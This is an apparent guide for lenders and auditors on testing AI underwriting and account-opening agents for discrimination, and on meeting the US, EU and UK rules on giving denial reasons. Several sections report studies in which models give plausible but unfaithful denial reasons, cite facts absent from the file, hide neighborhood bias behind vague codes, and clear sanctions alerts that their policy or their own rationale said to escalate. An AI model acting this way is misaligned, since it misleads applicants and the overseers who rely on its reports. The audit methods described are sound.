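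| C: "consider the applicant's whole situation" | 210 | 69 | 0.99 | 4.1% | 12% |

Re-run noise here is the share of files on which two runs disagree. Recent borrowers haven't had time to default, so the default rates can't come from the same 400 files. Instead, the lender gives each version the files of 2,000 older loans and checks how many of the loans it approves ended in default. This test leaves out everyone the lender turned down at the time, which *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calls the selective labels problem. If each version approves about 1,400 of the older loans, its default rate could also be off by a percentage point either way. The results suggest that B isn't much riskier than A, but they don't prove that it is equally safe.

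The law doesn't specify exactly how effective the alternative has to be. Under the old Regulation B, the test was whether less disparate means could reasonably meet the lender's need "as well", according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. For housing, HUD declined in 2013 to require that an alternative be "equally effective".

C has the highest approval ratio, but its lead over B is only two approvals. When two runs disagree on 12% of files, the number of approvals among 100 applicants varies from run to run with a standard deviation of

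√(100 × 0.12 / 2) = 2.4

Two extra approvals could therefore easily be luck, and the more versions a lender tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best result. If the versions were identical and had this much noise, the best result would on average be about 2 percentage points too high with three versions and about 4.6 points too high with 20. A lender could appear to improve its agent just by trying 20 wordings that make no difference.

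The lender should therefore confirm the result on files it did not use to choose a version. Suppose it runs each version ten times on 1,200 new files. A's ratio is again 0.91 and B's 0.96, but C's falls to 0.93. B is the better choice, and its decisions are also the most consistent. Running the original 400 files ten times would have reduced the noise, but the lender would still have chosen the version that happened to suit those particular applicants.

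### What a search can guarantee

Many models can be equally accurate because they can make their mistakes on different people. If a model is right about nine out of ten applicants, the mistake could fall on any of the ten, so ten sets of decisions are equally accurate. With 100 applicants and ten mistakes, there are about 17 trillion. Most of these don't correspond to any sensible lending rule, but Black and colleagues argue that, with some effort, developers can almost always find a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. They don't promise a large improvement, and the possible improvement is smaller when a model makes few errors.

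Laufer and colleagues worked out when accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with the second share weighted by how costly bad borrowers are. Suppose 94% of 3,000 white applicants and 92% of 1,000 Black applicants would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people and score 1, with a two-percentage-point gap in approval rates. Closing the gap with the smallest drop in score would mean turning away 60 white applicants who would have repaid. They make up 1.6% of all good borrowers, so the score would fall to 0.984.

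Any lender scoring below 0.984 could in principle close its gap without losing usefulness, and real lenders score far below that. For example, a lender that approves 80% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones scores 0.40 if both count equally. So a lender can't argue that its gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof doesn't show how to build a fairer model, and some of the rules it covers would require knowing in advance who will repay.

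Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A lender with full information about its applicants could still efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it liked. Real lenders have only samples, so the researchers tested a simple search on two public datasets. They trained 100 similar models, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and measured its gap on another.

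On income data, the search reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose for one type and fell for the others. On a much smaller German credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no significant improvement. It selected the model that turned out to have the smallest gap only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as picking one of 100 models at random would.

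A plaintiff's proposed alternative needs the same scrutiny. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone who has the data can always memorize the answers and so construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of applicants and no gap between groups on another. The equivalent for an agent is a long list of special instructions written to fit last year's files. Laufer and colleagues propose asking whether one can *reasonably project* that the alternative will do as well on new applicants, with a significantly smaller gap.

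### Instructions against bias

The easiest change to make to an agent is to add a sentence telling it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on models that screened job candidates. In simple tests, the instructions reduced differences by race and sex almost to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, even with the same instructions.

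The gaps consistently favored Black over white candidates and women over men. In lending, favoring those groups would also be disparate treatment. The size of the gaps was hard to predict. Given a company description from Meta, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

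The researchers had more success editing the models' internal calculations. They compared a model's average internal state for texts about Black and white people, and took the difference as a direction, *u*. During each decision, they moved the model's state, *v*, to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b*:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

They did the same for sex. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé revealed race only through membership in a college's alumni network, a clue that would remain if a lender simply hid names. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a general knowledge test. The researchers edited only models whose internals are public, and a lender that rents an agent usually can't make these edits.

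These results show why a lender should test an instruction inside the full agent, with its real policy and documents. They are 2025 results from hiring, so they don't establish how a current lending agent would behave. More specific instructions may work better, as they did in the SCOPED study of hiring agents.

### Whether the search is itself discrimination

If the example lender adopts version B because it approves more Black applicants, a white applicant whom version A would have approved but B denies could say that she lost her loan because of race. This could happen even though both versions approve 210 white applicants in the table, since they may not be the same 210 people. One industry commenter similarly complained to the CFPB that its old rule encouraged "outcome balancing".

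*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, supports the objection. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

The main reply is that the lender chooses B before anyone applies under it, and B applies the same standards to everyone without using race. *Ricci* itself allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. *Inclusive Communities* adds that "mere awareness of race" doesn't doom an effort to solve a problem with race-neutral tools. Some commenters told the CFPB that borrowers, unlike college applicants, don't compete for a fixed number of places. That argument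 helps when a new version only adds approvals, but not when it also denies people the old version would have approved.

The objection is weak against a lender that corrects an unjustified practice, but stronger against one that tries 100 wordings until the approval ratio reaches 1. The lender has a good reason to choose Version B apart from race, because that version makes the agent follow the lender's actual standard. The lender can use group results to find the problem and confirm that it was fixed, but it shouldn't set a target ratio or reverse approvals to balance the numbers. Choosing between two equally good versions solely by their racial results falls between these cases, and a lender should get legal advice before doing it.

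### Why a lender might still run the test

Lenders that make no home loans may still have reasons to test for disparate impact, because they still risk state enforcement and private lawsuits. One anonymous commenter cited this risk in telling the CFPB that its rule was unlikely to change the structure of banks' fair lending programs much.

The lender also has a commercial reason to use Version B, which would approve about 30 more of its 1,000 Black applicants a year at a similar default rate. Those loans should be profitable.

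The main argument against testing is that it creates a record. Black and colleagues think that if a lender found and rejected a fairer version, that version could be evidence that the lender knew of a fairer option. Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing lenders for this, since even a lender that searches honestly will sometimes reject the version that later proves fairest. The lender can reduce the risk if, before the search, it writes down how large an improvement it requires and how much extra default risk it will accept, and then adopts any version that meets those terms on fresh files.

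## Giving reasons, and checking that they are true

Even with version B, the example lender's agent would deny about 1,230 of its 4,000 referred files a year. The lender must give each of those applicants the reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. An agent will readily give reasons that sound convincing, but the lender has to know whether they are the real reasons for the denial.

### What a US lender must disclose

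The main duty to give reasons is in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If a denial notice states only the right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

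The notice must give specific principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Regulation B doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. But each reason must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", so a lender breaks the rule if it gives a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

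The commentary on Regulation B has separate instructions for credit scoring and for "judgmental" systems. The regulation treats any system other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental, so an agent most likely counts as one. If so, the reasons a lender gives must relate to factors in the record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". It would be odd if applicants were entitled to less accurate reasons when an agent makes the decision, though a lender could point out that an agent isn't a person.

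When scoring neither approves nor denies an application and the file is referred for a judgmental assessment that leads to a denial, the commentary requires reasons from both stages. Lenders could easily overlook this rule. The warehouse worker's credit score of 668 was too low for automatic approval. If the agent then denies her because of her short time in delivery work, a notice that mentions only the delivery work omits the scoring stage.

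The lender can't give "incomplete application" as the reason if it had enough information to decide. If it needed more information that the applicant could provide, it may deny the application as incomplete or send a written request with a reasonable deadline. The auditor should check that the agent makes this choice the same way for every group.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties that depend on where the lender got its information. If a denial is based even partly on a credit report, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. It must also tell the applicant about the right to a free copy within 60 days and the right to dispute errors. If the damaging information came from another third party, such as a landlord, the lender must tell the applicant that they can ask in writing what kind of information it was.

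*Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that the same rent record can give an applicant different rights depending on its source. An agent may collect rent history from a reporting agency for one applicant and from a landlord for the next. Unless the agent's log shows the source of each fact, the lender won't know which notice to send. Listing the factors that lowered an applicant's credit score doesn't replace giving the specific reasons for the denial.

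### Whether the Bureau's guidance on algorithms still stands

The CFPB twice explained how the notice rules apply to complex models. In a May 2022 circular, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In September 2023, it considered whether lenders could rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons didn't fit (CFPB, 2023). Its answer was "in many circumstances, no", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

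The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents the Bureau withdrew that day, a step that SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes as "not necessarily final". Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same content as the 2022 circular. The number may be a mistake for 2022-03, so a lender would need to find the document itself before relying on the reported circular.

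The withdrawal has a limited effect because the circulars interpreted a rule that is still in force. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. NCLC (2025) explains how borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

Under the appendix to Regulation B, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, so lenders can argue that the checklist is enough. But if an agent denied someone because they do delivery work, ticking the box for length of employment is hard to defend as proper use.

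From January 1, 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks must also show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. For an agent, that data could include bank statements, letters and the results of every database search. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

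### The European Union and the United Kingdom

A US notice can consist of a few short phrases, while EU law puts more weight on how the lender used a person's data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules in two credit cases. On December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a lender probably can't avoid the rules by having an employee sign the denial if its staff accept nearly all of an agent's recommendations.

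The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On February 27, 2025, the Court held that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm wouldn't be enough, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The judgment also suggests that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result would be an acceptable explanation. A lender can find this out by changing the data in the applicant's file and re-running the agent.

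Two newer EU laws add to this:

- The **AI Act** gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. It depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, however, and the Commission's proposed postponement covers that part of the Act.
- The new **Consumer Credit Directive** applies from November 20, 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a person to explain the assessment, hear the borrower's view and review the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, so it would help someone who wanted a car loan but not the warehouse worker.

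The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets lenders make more decisions without meaningful human involvement. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity, and lenders must still tell applicants about an automated decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

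### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. If the agent has already denied an application, the model works from the file and the denial, with no record of its own internal calculations. It is likely to produce a reason that would justify denying such a file, but that may not be why the agent denied it. Similarly, an underwriter who had to defend a colleague's decision from the file alone could write a sensible reason that wasn't the colleague's.

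Having the agent reason before it decides helps, because the decision can then depend on what it has written. But a factor can influence both the reasoning and the decision without being mentioned.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models for such factors in loan approval, hiring and university admission decisions. Their software proposes a factor, creates versions of each application with and without it, and compares the decisions. It flags the factor if the decisions differ significantly but the model's reasoning doesn't cite the factor as a justification. Across the three tasks, it flagged race and sex, as well as less obvious factors such as English proficiency and how formally a person writes. A lender should take the last two seriously, since they can stand in for national origin or education.

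Karvonen and Marks (2025) saw something similar in their hiring experiments, where the models' decisions differed by race and sex but their written reasoning showed no sign of it. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

### Testing the stated reasons

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the file and seeing what the agent does. As with the paired re-runs, each run should start from the application as the person first submitted it and use the version of the agent that made the decision.

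1. **Re-run the file unchanged,** perhaps 20 times, and note both the decisions and the reasons. If the agent denies the file every time but blames debt in 11 runs, employment in six and unverified income in three, the reason on the notice was partly a matter of luck. If it denies the file in only half the runs, the facts can explain why the case was close but not why this applicant lost.

2. **Correct the cited problem and re-run.** The correction should go just past the lender's standard. For a debt burden of 47%, the auditor could lower a car payment until the burden is 42%, changing it in the credit report and bank statements as well. Cutting the burden to 15% might make the applicant so strong that the agent overlooks every other problem.

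3. **Correct all the cited problems together and re-run.** If the agent still denies the application, something missing from the notice is probably responsible.

4. **Put each cited problem back by itself.** This shows whether that problem is enough for a denial when the others are gone.

5. **Change facts that the notice doesn't cite,** such as the applicant's name, neighborhood, type of work or style of writing.

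The auditor should also make some harmless edits, such as changing an employer's street number. If these also change the decisions, the agent may be reacting to signs of editing.

Suppose the auditor at the example lender selects 200 denials that the agent repeats in nearly every run. Each notice cites debt burden and at least one other problem. When the auditor corrects only the debt burden, the agent approves 70 of the applications in most runs and still denies the other 130.

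It is tempting to conclude that 130 of the 200 notices, or 65%, gave a false reason. But consider one applicant with a debt burden of 47% and an eight-month job gap:

| Debt burden | Job gap | Agent approves |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Eight months | 0 of 20 runs |
| 42% | Eight months | 1 of 20 runs |
| 47% | None | 2 of 20 runs |
| 42% | None | 19 of 20 runs |

Correcting either problem alone makes almost no difference, because the other is enough for a denial. An auditor who corrected only one problem at a time would wrongly dismiss both reasons.

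The auditor can estimate how much each problem matters by averaging the effect of correcting it with and without the other problem present. Correcting the debt burden adds 1 approval if the gap remains and 17 if the gap has been corrected, for an average of 9. Correcting the gap adds 2 approvals if the debt burden remains and 18 if it has been corrected, for an average of 10. These averages, called Shapley values, sum to the 19 approvals gained by correcting both problems. They are nearly equal here, so the notice should give both reasons. Four cited problems would require 16 versions of the file, so this method is better suited to a sample of denials than to all of them.

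For the 200 denials, steps 2 to 4 might give these results:

| What the agent does | Denials | What this suggests about the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Approves once the debt burden is corrected | 70 | Debt burden mattered |
| Approves only after the other problems are corrected too, and denies again if the debt burden alone is put back | 75 | Debt burden and the other problems were each enough for a denial |
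| Approves only after the other problems are corrected, whatever the debt burden | 15 | Debt burden made no difference |
| Denies even with every cited problem corrected | 40 | Something is missing |

Debt burden mattered in at least 145 cases. It appears to be a false reason in 15, far fewer than the 130 that the first correction suggested. In the remaining 40, debt may have contributed, but those applicants could fix everything on the notice, reapply and be denied again.

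Step 5 may show what the agent was reacting to in those 40 cases. Suppose it approves 22 of them when the applicant's weekend delivery work is changed to weekend bookkeeping at the same pay, five when the neighborhood is changed, and one when the name is changed. The 22 notices should have mentioned the applicant's second job. A neighborhood effect would point to possible redlining, and adding the neighborhood to the notice wouldn't make redlining lawful. The auditor should choose the changes in advance and confirm any effect on other files, because some will appear to have an effect by chance.

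A reason can pass these tests and still conceal unequal treatment. The bus driver's notice cited employment history, and the agent would probably have approved him without the job gap. But it approved the dispatcher despite her longer gap, after asking her to explain it. An agent might likewise accept a debt burden of 45% from most applicants but require 42% from residents of one district. If the auditor lowered a resident's burden to 42%, the agent would approve the application, which would seem to confirm that debt was the problem. The auditor still has to compare applicants to find the double standard.

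The auditor should also compare how accurate the notices are for each group. Suppose 80 of the 200 denials went to Black applicants and 120 to white applicants, and the notice left something out for 26 of the Black applicants (33%) and 14 of the white applicants (12%). Even if the agent denied both groups at the same rate, Black applicants would get worse advice about how to qualify next time.

### Differences hidden in the reasons

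*Hidden in the Reasons*, a November 2026 study from the University of Washington, tested whether models give different reasons for denying the same applicant in different neighborhoods. The researchers started with real 2023 applications for home-purchase loans in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They matched each neighborhood with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area, which gave them 8,373 pairs.

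The two versions of an application had the same income, loan amount, debt burden and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). They differed only in the neighborhood's relative income and its percentage of minority residents. Four small open models had to approve or deny each version and choose their reasons from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report to the government. Across four sets of instructions, the models made 267,936 decisions.

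Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often than the matched versions in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 55% of the minority-neighborhood versions and 34% of the matched ones, a difference of 20.6 points. None of the nine codes mentions the neighborhood, so a model that reacted to it had to cite another reason.

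The researchers then looked only at pairs in which the model denied both versions. All four models usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version. Mistral had almost no gap in its decisions, but for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York it gave an average of 3.5 reasons, compared with 2.6 for the matched white neighborhoods. An audit of only Mistral's approvals and denials would have missed this difference.

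Some of the reasons had little or no basis in the file. Three models cited collateral (the home's value as security) more often in minority neighborhoods, even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The prompt contained no credit history, but a version of Llama adapted for finance cited it in 53% of denials in Black neighborhoods in Georgia and 46% in the matched neighborhoods.

The vaguest code, "Other", gives a denied applicant nothing to correct or dispute, and it showed some of the widest gaps. Mistral used it for 51% of denials in Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 8% in the matched white neighborhoods.

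**Instructions against bias** had mixed effects. The researchers added a general instruction to be fair and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an explicit instruction to ignore the neighborhood, or a statement that the model was a fair lending examiner. These are the average gaps in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 | Llama Open Finance | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
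|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Be fair | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The explicit instruction worked best overall, but it still left large gaps in both Llama models and slightly widened the one in Qwen. The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Without an added instruction, the four models used "Other" significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That rose to 35 with the general instruction and 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 with the explicit instruction. The researchers' conclusion that anti-bias instructions make the use of "Other" more unequal therefore holds for two of the three instructions. With the explicit instruction, however, Llama 3.1 began citing credit history more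 often for minority neighborhoods in ten of its 15 combinations.

The study has several limits, and most of them concern the size of the effects:

- The files lacked credit scores, savings and employment history. With so little to go on, the models may have leaned on the neighborhood more than they would with a full file.
- The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents outright. A lender shouldn't give its agent that figure, and an address is a weaker signal.
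- The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The researchers also used a chat format that three of them weren't trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions.
- Real lenders had denied every one of the source applications. The results can't show how the models would treat applicants whom lenders approve, and the gaps could be much smaller in an ordinary mix of files.

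The last limit also affects the comparison with human lenders. To measure how closely the models' reasons matched the lender's, the researchers divided the number of codes that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. The average was between 0.21 and 0.40, so the overlap was small. It was slightly lower for minority neighborhoods in three models, but by no more than about 0.02 on average. A poor match doesn't prove that the models' reasons were wrong, since the lenders had information the models never saw.

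Lenders' own reasons for denial also differ by race. The study cites work by Horowitz, Ky and Starling at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who examined confidential mortgage data from 2018 to 2021. They found that lenders were more likely to give "Other" as a reason to applicants of color than to comparable white applicants, and less likely to cite insufficient collateral. The models were more likely to give both reasons to applicants of color. An agent that imitated past denial notices could therefore learn to give vaguer reasons to some groups than to others.

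The percentages from such small, older models shouldn't guide expectations for a current agent, but the method is easy to copy. An auditor who has already run pairs of files can count the reasons in each pair as well as the decisions, and use McNemar's test on each reason code.

### Fixed codes or free text

A lender can have its agent choose from a fixed list of reason codes or write reasons in its own words. Fixed codes are much easier to audit. The auditor can count how often each group receives each code and link every code to a correction for the tests above. The agent also can't invent a reason that isn't on the list.

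The agent can, however, pick a reason code that doesn't fit. If it distrusts an applicant's weekend delivery work and the closest code is "employment history", the applicant may look for a new main job even though the weekend work was the problem. Codes can also hide differences in treatment. Two applicants might both receive "unable to verify income", even though the agent asked one of them for three more documents and never contacted the other.

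Free text can give the warehouse worker a useful reason, such as "We did not count your delivery income because you have done this work for only eight months." An auditor can test that reason by changing eight months to 14 and checking whether the agent then counts the income. But the agent can also write a false reason that sounds just as specific, or give one group more helpful advice than another. Comparing thousands of differently worded letters takes a person or another model, and either may judge them inconsistently.

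The best arrangement is probably a long list of specific reasons written for this lender, each with blanks for facts from the file. "Time in second job" could be one entry, with blanks for the type of work and the number of months. Ordinary software can then check that the facts exist and match the record, which would have stopped a model from citing credit history in a file that contained none. The lender should not accept "Other" as a final reason. If no entry fits, the agent should send the file to an employee, who can write a reason and decide whether the list needs a new entry.

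The agent should also record its judgments as it makes them, such as which income it counted and whether it accepted a letter. The software can then draw up the notice from these entries instead of from an explanation the agent gives afterward. If the agent recorded that it accepted a job gap, the notice can't cite the gap as a reason for the denial. The recorded judgments may not be what led to the decision, so the lender still needs to run the correction tests on a sample of denials.

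## Account opening and identity checks

A US bank that refuses someone a checking account often doesn't have to explain why, whereas a lender that denies credit must give the applicant specific, accurate reasons. The main law against credit discrimination doesn't cover the bank's refusal either. Account-opening decisions are still just as open to unequal treatment as lending decisions, and the harm is often a delay or another request for documents.

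### What the agent judges

Banks must verify the identity of new customers, a process called "know your customer". They also must not serve people on government sanctions lists. Suppose a delivery driver named Abdurrahman applies online for a checking account.

1. Screening software finds a listed man called Abd al-Rahman with the same surname. *Are these two spellings of one name, and is this the same person?* The driver was born in 1991 and the listed man in 1974, which should settle it.
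2. He uploads his passport and a gas bill that leaves out his apartment number. *Is the bill convincing proof of his address?*
3. He wants to deposit $9,000, which he says he got for a used car. *Is that plausible?*
4. *The agent can open the account, ask for the bill of sale, hold the application for an employee or refuse.*

Most public evidence that banks use agents for account opening and identity checks comes from suppliers and consultants. FinTech Global's *AI agents move from pilot to workforce in bank compliance* cites Capgemini research in which only 10% of financial institutions had deployed agents at scale, while 59% of banks saw customer onboarding as a leading candidate for a large rollout. It also describes a product from Duna in which one agent reads identity documents and checks sanctions lists and another ranks the alerts. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*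 reports that JPMorgan was building an agent-based system to cut onboarding from as much as five days to under a minute, but this was a plan and doesn't show how the system performs.

How much the agent decides depends on the system's design. In BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026), the agent summarizes the identity, sanctions and fraud checks for a human reviewer. In BCG's *The Know Your Customer Agentic AI Revolution*, the system sends only "genuine high-risk cases" to a person, so software decides all the others.

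### Errors in matching names

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match to the US sanctions list. TransUnion, which produced the report, had compared only first and last names. When *TransUnion v. Ramirez* reached the Supreme Court in 2021, the case covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files.

KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* reports that agents are eliminating 80% to 90% of false sanctions alerts. It names no bank, and the figure means little without the number of real matches the agents also cleared.

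Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, measured both kinds of error. He built 12,200 invented customers from the UK and EU sanctions lists, including listed people under alternative spellings and innocent people with similar names. Screening software raised the alerts, and three open models then either cleared each one or escalated it to an investigator. A written policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the birth dates truly conflicted or the names were truly different. Huyut compared the models with a fixed rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted.

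| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The first column leaves out 21 customers whose birth dates Huyut generated wrongly. When they were included, the models seemed about as safe as the rule. Leaving them out partly guarantees the rule's perfect score, because none of the remaining listed customers had a conflicting birth date, but the models still cleared people whom the policy required them to escalate. One model cleared alerts even though its written rationale was to escalate them.

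The largest errors came earlier, in name screening. The software found every listed person when the name matched exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. Adding a second matching method raised that to 74%. People missed at this stage never reach the agent. A bank can catch more of them by loosening the match, but it will then stop more innocent people whose names have several spellings.

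Huyut didn't compare false alerts by ethnic group, but there are good reasons to expect differences. Sanctions lists contain many more names from some countries than from others, and some communities share a small number of common names. Birth dates are also less useful for ruling out false matches for some people. Many refugees' papers give January 1 because nobody recorded the real date, and a list entry may contain only a year.

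### Which US discrimination laws apply

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, so it applies to an overdraft line but not to the checking account itself. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover checking accounts either. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants, but its list of them doesn't include banks.

The main federal protection is Section 1981, a law dating from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. The Supreme Court has held that it also protects people from discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Courts have disagreed about whether it bars private companies from discriminating by citizenship. It doesn't cover religion or sex, and it requires proof of intentional discrimination. The applicant must also show that the bank would have treated them differently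 if not for their race.

Section 1981 probably gives people with Arabic names no claim if the software stops more of them only because the sanctions list contains more Arabic names. But if the agent clears an applicant named John with a misspelled surname and demands more documents from one named Abdurrahman whose match is equally weak, that is disparate treatment, and Abdurrahman may have a claim.

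State laws can go further. California's Unruh Act applies to business establishments of every kind and covers religion, sex, citizenship and immigration status, among other characteristics.

In 2022 the CFPB tried to fill the gap in federal law by telling examiners to treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice in any financial service. A federal court threw out that change, and the Bureau's appeal ended in May 2025, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported.

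### When a bank must explain itself

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US bank must notify an applicant if it refuses an account even partly because of a consumer report, such as a ChexSystems report on the applicant's past bank accounts. The notice must cover the same points about the report as it does for a loan, but it doesn't have to say what in the report led to the refusal. If the agent refused the account only because it judged the driver's gas bill unconvincing, federal law generally requires no explanation.

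When a bank suspects a crime such as money laundering, it may have to file a suspicious activity report with the government. It must not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal its existence, because that could alert a suspect. Banks have often taken this as a reason to tell customers nothing.

On September 2, 2026, five federal agencies issued FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports. Under the statement, a bank may discuss the facts behind a report as long as it doesn't reveal the report itself, even if the customer could guess from those facts that a report exists. For example, the bank can ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud.

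The statement permits explanations but does not require them. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should require them.

An agent that writes to customers shouldn't be able to see whether the bank has filed a report of suspicious activity, because it might disclose the report. The bank also shouldn't withhold specific reasons for its decisions only from the people it has reported, since the omission could reveal the report. It is safest to write the explanation from the underlying facts before anyone decides whether to file.

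The rules on records also make an audit harder. Regulation B's 25-month record-keeping requirement applies to credit, and the federal identity-check rules don't require records on people the bank turns away, because they define a customer as someone who opens an account. Banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report either, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. A bank that follows only these minimums may have detailed records on the people it suspected and almost none on those it cleared, so it should keep the agent's complete log for both.

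### The debanking order

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). It targets banks that restrict services or worsen their terms because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavors for political reasons. The definition includes indirect restrictions and covers applicants, so extra document requests could count.

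The order directs regulators to investigate banks but gives customers no right to sue. It also can't extend the statutes it cites. Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the order relies largely on laws against unfair practices, which a federal court had already held don't cover discrimination.

Regulators have since acted on several fronts:

- The OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule against using "reputation risk" to push banks into dropping customers. It binds the regulators, not the banks, and took effect on June 9, 2026, according to FDIC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026) explains.
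- On October 14, 2026, the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services on the forbidden grounds.
- The CFPB then moved against the same nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that this could exceed the Bureau's authority.

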